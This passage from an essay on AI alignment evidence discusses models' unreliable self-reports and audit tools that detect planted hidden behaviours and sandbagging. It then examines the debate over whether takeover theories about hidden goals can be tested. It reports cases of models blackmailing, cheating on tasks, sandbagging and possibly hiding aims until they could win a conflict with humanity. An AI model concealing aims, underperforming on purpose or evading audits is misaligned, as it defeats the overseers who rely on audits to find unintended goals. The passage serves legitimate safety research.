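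A model's report about itself was therefore no better than its estimate for AI agents in general. It was also more favourable. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models' estimates for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent. When Blandfort and Pawar asked one Llama model how often it would give up a correct answer, it estimated 0 per cent for every subject. These findings are compatible with the results of Binder and colleagues, because a network may compute a single short answer in the course of predicting it, but it does not compute a rate across many situations on any one occasion.

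Training can improve such reports, but Blandfort and Pawar found that it also changes the behaviour, so that the model partly describes what it was like before the training. Shenoy and colleagues avoid much of this problem with a small removable add-on. They made several hundred models with known planted behaviours, trained the add-on to make each of them state its behaviour, and then attached it to models it had never met. On AuditBench an investigator with this tool succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, against 53 per cent for the next best tool in their comparison. (Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for their own best tool, so the lead may be smaller than it looks.)

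They also tried the add-on on a replica of the model that aimed to please reward models. With the add-on, the replica revealed 16 of the 52 quirks, compared with 2 without it, but never the aim behind them. False alarms are also common. The add-on reported sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of answers from two models that did it and 15.8 per cent of answers from comparable models that did not, so one such answer only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. *WaXup* (2026), a newer method of the same kind, improves on an ordinary add-on in every category of AuditBench. It addresses the ordinary add-on's tendency to memorise the models it trains on, which would make its reports useless for a new model.

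Honesty may be easier to teach than self-knowledge. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and found that the models were then more likely to confess a hidden objective when questioned. This training helps only if the model can describe the objective.

### Other cases and other models

The best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's comparison was the behaviour of other models in the same situations. Developers could use it when they can safely test an older model but not a new one. It works well when models have much in common. Models largely agree on which school subjects are hard, and the correlation there was 0.83. The correlation was −0.09 in one test of whether an agent follows a company's policies, where models differ a great deal. Other models' behaviour therefore helps least with an aim that only one model has, which is what an auditor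 most wants to know about.

The model's own behaviour in related cases should be better evidence, but it isn't always. Blandfort and Pawar had a program invent new scenarios similar to those in each test and observed the model's behaviour in them. The correlation averaged only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 for harmful acts by agents working in a fictional company. Two scenarios can seem alike to a person but differ in ways that affect the model. Testers can check which similarities matter by using them to predict behaviour they can observe, before relying on them for a case they can't.

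### Cookies at the office

Barnett and colleagues wrote their essay against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that an AI more powerful than humanity, built with anything like current methods, would have preferences its makers did not intend and would kill everyone in the course of satisfying them. Barnett and colleagues argue that this theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes testable predictions only about machines that do not exist yet.

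Barnett and colleagues particularly object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call language models a noisy source of evidence, because developers have repeatedly trained them to sound friendly and many different goals could lead a model to play a friendly part. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of anybody. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous, may be planning to poison everyone, or may have some other motive. Without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning hypothesis is implausible, and they think the same of the hypothesis that friendly AI models are hiding murderous goals.

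This is a good answer to anyone who infers that a bad goal is likely merely because many bad goals fit the behaviour, but it is a weaker reason for confidence. We dismiss the poisoning hypothesis because we know a lot about colleagues. Hardly any of them want to kill us, and people have eaten office baking for generations without harm, including many times when the baker could have poisoned them without being caught. We have no comparable record for AI models with great power. The colleague also wasn't produced by rewarding whatever looked generous, thousands of times over. If she had been, her cookies would be weaker evidence of her motives.

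The essay also treats everyday experience as evidence against the theory. Millions of people use AI models in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone, although the theory "would most naturally predict" it. If the theory does predict this, then observation counts against it, and it is falsifiable. Barnett and colleagues might answer that the theory's defenders reinterpret it whenever the evidence is unfavourable. That may be a fair criticism of the defenders, but other people can still work out what the theory implies and check it.

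Yudkowsky and Soares cite behaviour of existing models, including blackmail in Anthropic's experiments and cheating on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human failings, so they don't support a theory of "alien drives". But developers may not have intended an aim even if it is human. One reader of the essay added that a human being with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous too, because other people do not share all his preferences. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's live exercise of July 2026 fall far short of a plan to kill everyone, but they are stronger evidence of unintended behaviour outside a simulation than either side had in 2025.

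Suppose one theory predicts that models will behave well until they could win a conflict with humanity, and another predicts that they will behave well even after that. Both predict the same behaviour before that point, so nothing observed before then can refute one without refuting the other. If being unfalsifiable in this way is a fault in the pessimistic theory, it is also a fault in the optimistic one. The two theories may still differ in probability, since one may be simpler or fit better with what we know about training.

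### A test that comes too late

Yudkowsky and Soares say the greatest difficulty is "the gap between before and after" an AI becomes strong enough that it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. Engineers can test their ideas only on the weaker AI that exists before that point, but the ideas have to work on the stronger one at the first attempt.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp gap between a powerless AI and one that could conquer the world. They see many stages in between, and compare the middle ones to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't wipe out humanity. They argue that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way that cars and planes became safer: people used them, noticed problems and corrected them.

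Yudkowsky and Soares answer that slow growth would not help. They say that if people tried to enslave dragons, it would not matter how slowly the dragons matured, because the adults would still "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues point out that dragons don't exist, so we don't know whether maturing slowly would make them safer.

This depends on whether a model's conduct at one level of power is a guide to its successor's conduct at the next, so the dragon and Microsoft examples can't settle it. Developers can test this assumption repeatedly as models become more powerful, by forecasting from one model how the next will use a slightly larger opportunity and checking whether they were right. But all the earlier forecasts could succeed and the last one still fail, if the models had an aim that was worth acting on only when success was certain.

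For the aim to stay hidden, every model along the way would have to recognise that it was too early to act on it, and conceal it well enough that nobody noticed. Some would probably slip up, which supports Barnett and colleagues. But if developers correct only the misbehaviour they catch, they may be left with the models that hide it best, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. The improvement since GPT-1 came from fixing problems that people could see, so we can't use it to decide between these possibilities.

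Another reader of the essay thought it silly to demand empirical evidence for a logical argument about future systems. If a person can devise a deceptive strategy that present models can't carry out, that is a reason to worry about later models. But devising the strategy shows only that it is possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim much more.

### What the charge amounts to

People who call a claim about hidden goals unfalsifiable may mean that it is meaningless, that nobody can test it now, or that it has little support.

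The claim "This model would seize control if it expected to succeed" is meaningful, because it specifies a stimulus condition and a manifestation, and anyone can describe what it would be like to observe them. In principle, one superhuman AI that left people alive would refute the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but nobody would be left to record a result that confirmed it. Schlick's test for life after death has a similar problem, since a person who did not survive death could not record that result.

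Nobody can put a machine that does not exist into a position of power, and it would be reckless to do so with one that does. This rules out a direct test of the claim, but not indirect evidence. In Carnap's terms, the claim is confirmable without being testable, like the claim about the healthy woman before her doctors knew what to look for in her blood. Our uncertainty should remain large until someone finds a comparably reliable sign for AI models, but the lack of a test does not make the claim less probable.

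The argument about the cookies supports the complaint of poor support, which is a serious objection to the book's main thesis. Showing that any superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone requires evidence that this outcome is almost unavoidable, and the CoinRun programs that run past coins do not provide it. There is much better support for the more modest claim that some models have aims which their developers did not intend and their tests did not reveal. CoinRun is a small-scale example. An assurance that a particular model has *no* hidden aim also needs support, and it can be no more reliable than the methods used to look for such an aim.

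### Observations that would change the odds

An observation makes a claim more probable if it is more likely to occur when the claim is true than when it is false. This applies, for example, to the claim that a particular model would pursue an aim its developers did not intend if it expected to get away with it.

| Observation | Probability of the claim | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams, working blind, describe the same aim, and their description correctly predicts what the model does in new situations | much higher | the teams may have used a tool that tends to invent that aim |
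| The model breaks rules more often when researchers suppress its internal representation of being tested | higher | they may have disturbed something else |
| It exploits a small but real opportunity that showed no sign of being staged | higher | it may have misunderstood its instructions |
| Auditors who have found most of the *unplanned* aims in similar models find nothing in this one | lower | this aim may be of a new kind |
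| Its conduct stays good as its real opportunities grow, as forecasts from weaker models predicted | lower | a sufficiently patient model would behave in the same way |
| It says that it would never do such a thing | almost unchanged | nearly every model says so |
| It has another million ordinary, friendly conversations | almost unchanged | both hypotheses predict them |

No auditor yet has the record that the fourth row requires. Researchers can look up the answer only when they planted the aim themselves. Auditors could still build such a record for unplanned aims by making predictions. When they think they have found an aim, they can write down what it implies for a situation that nobody has tried, and then test a copy of the model in that situation. Marks and colleagues did the same kind of check when they held back five of the quirks to see whether their model would exploit those too.
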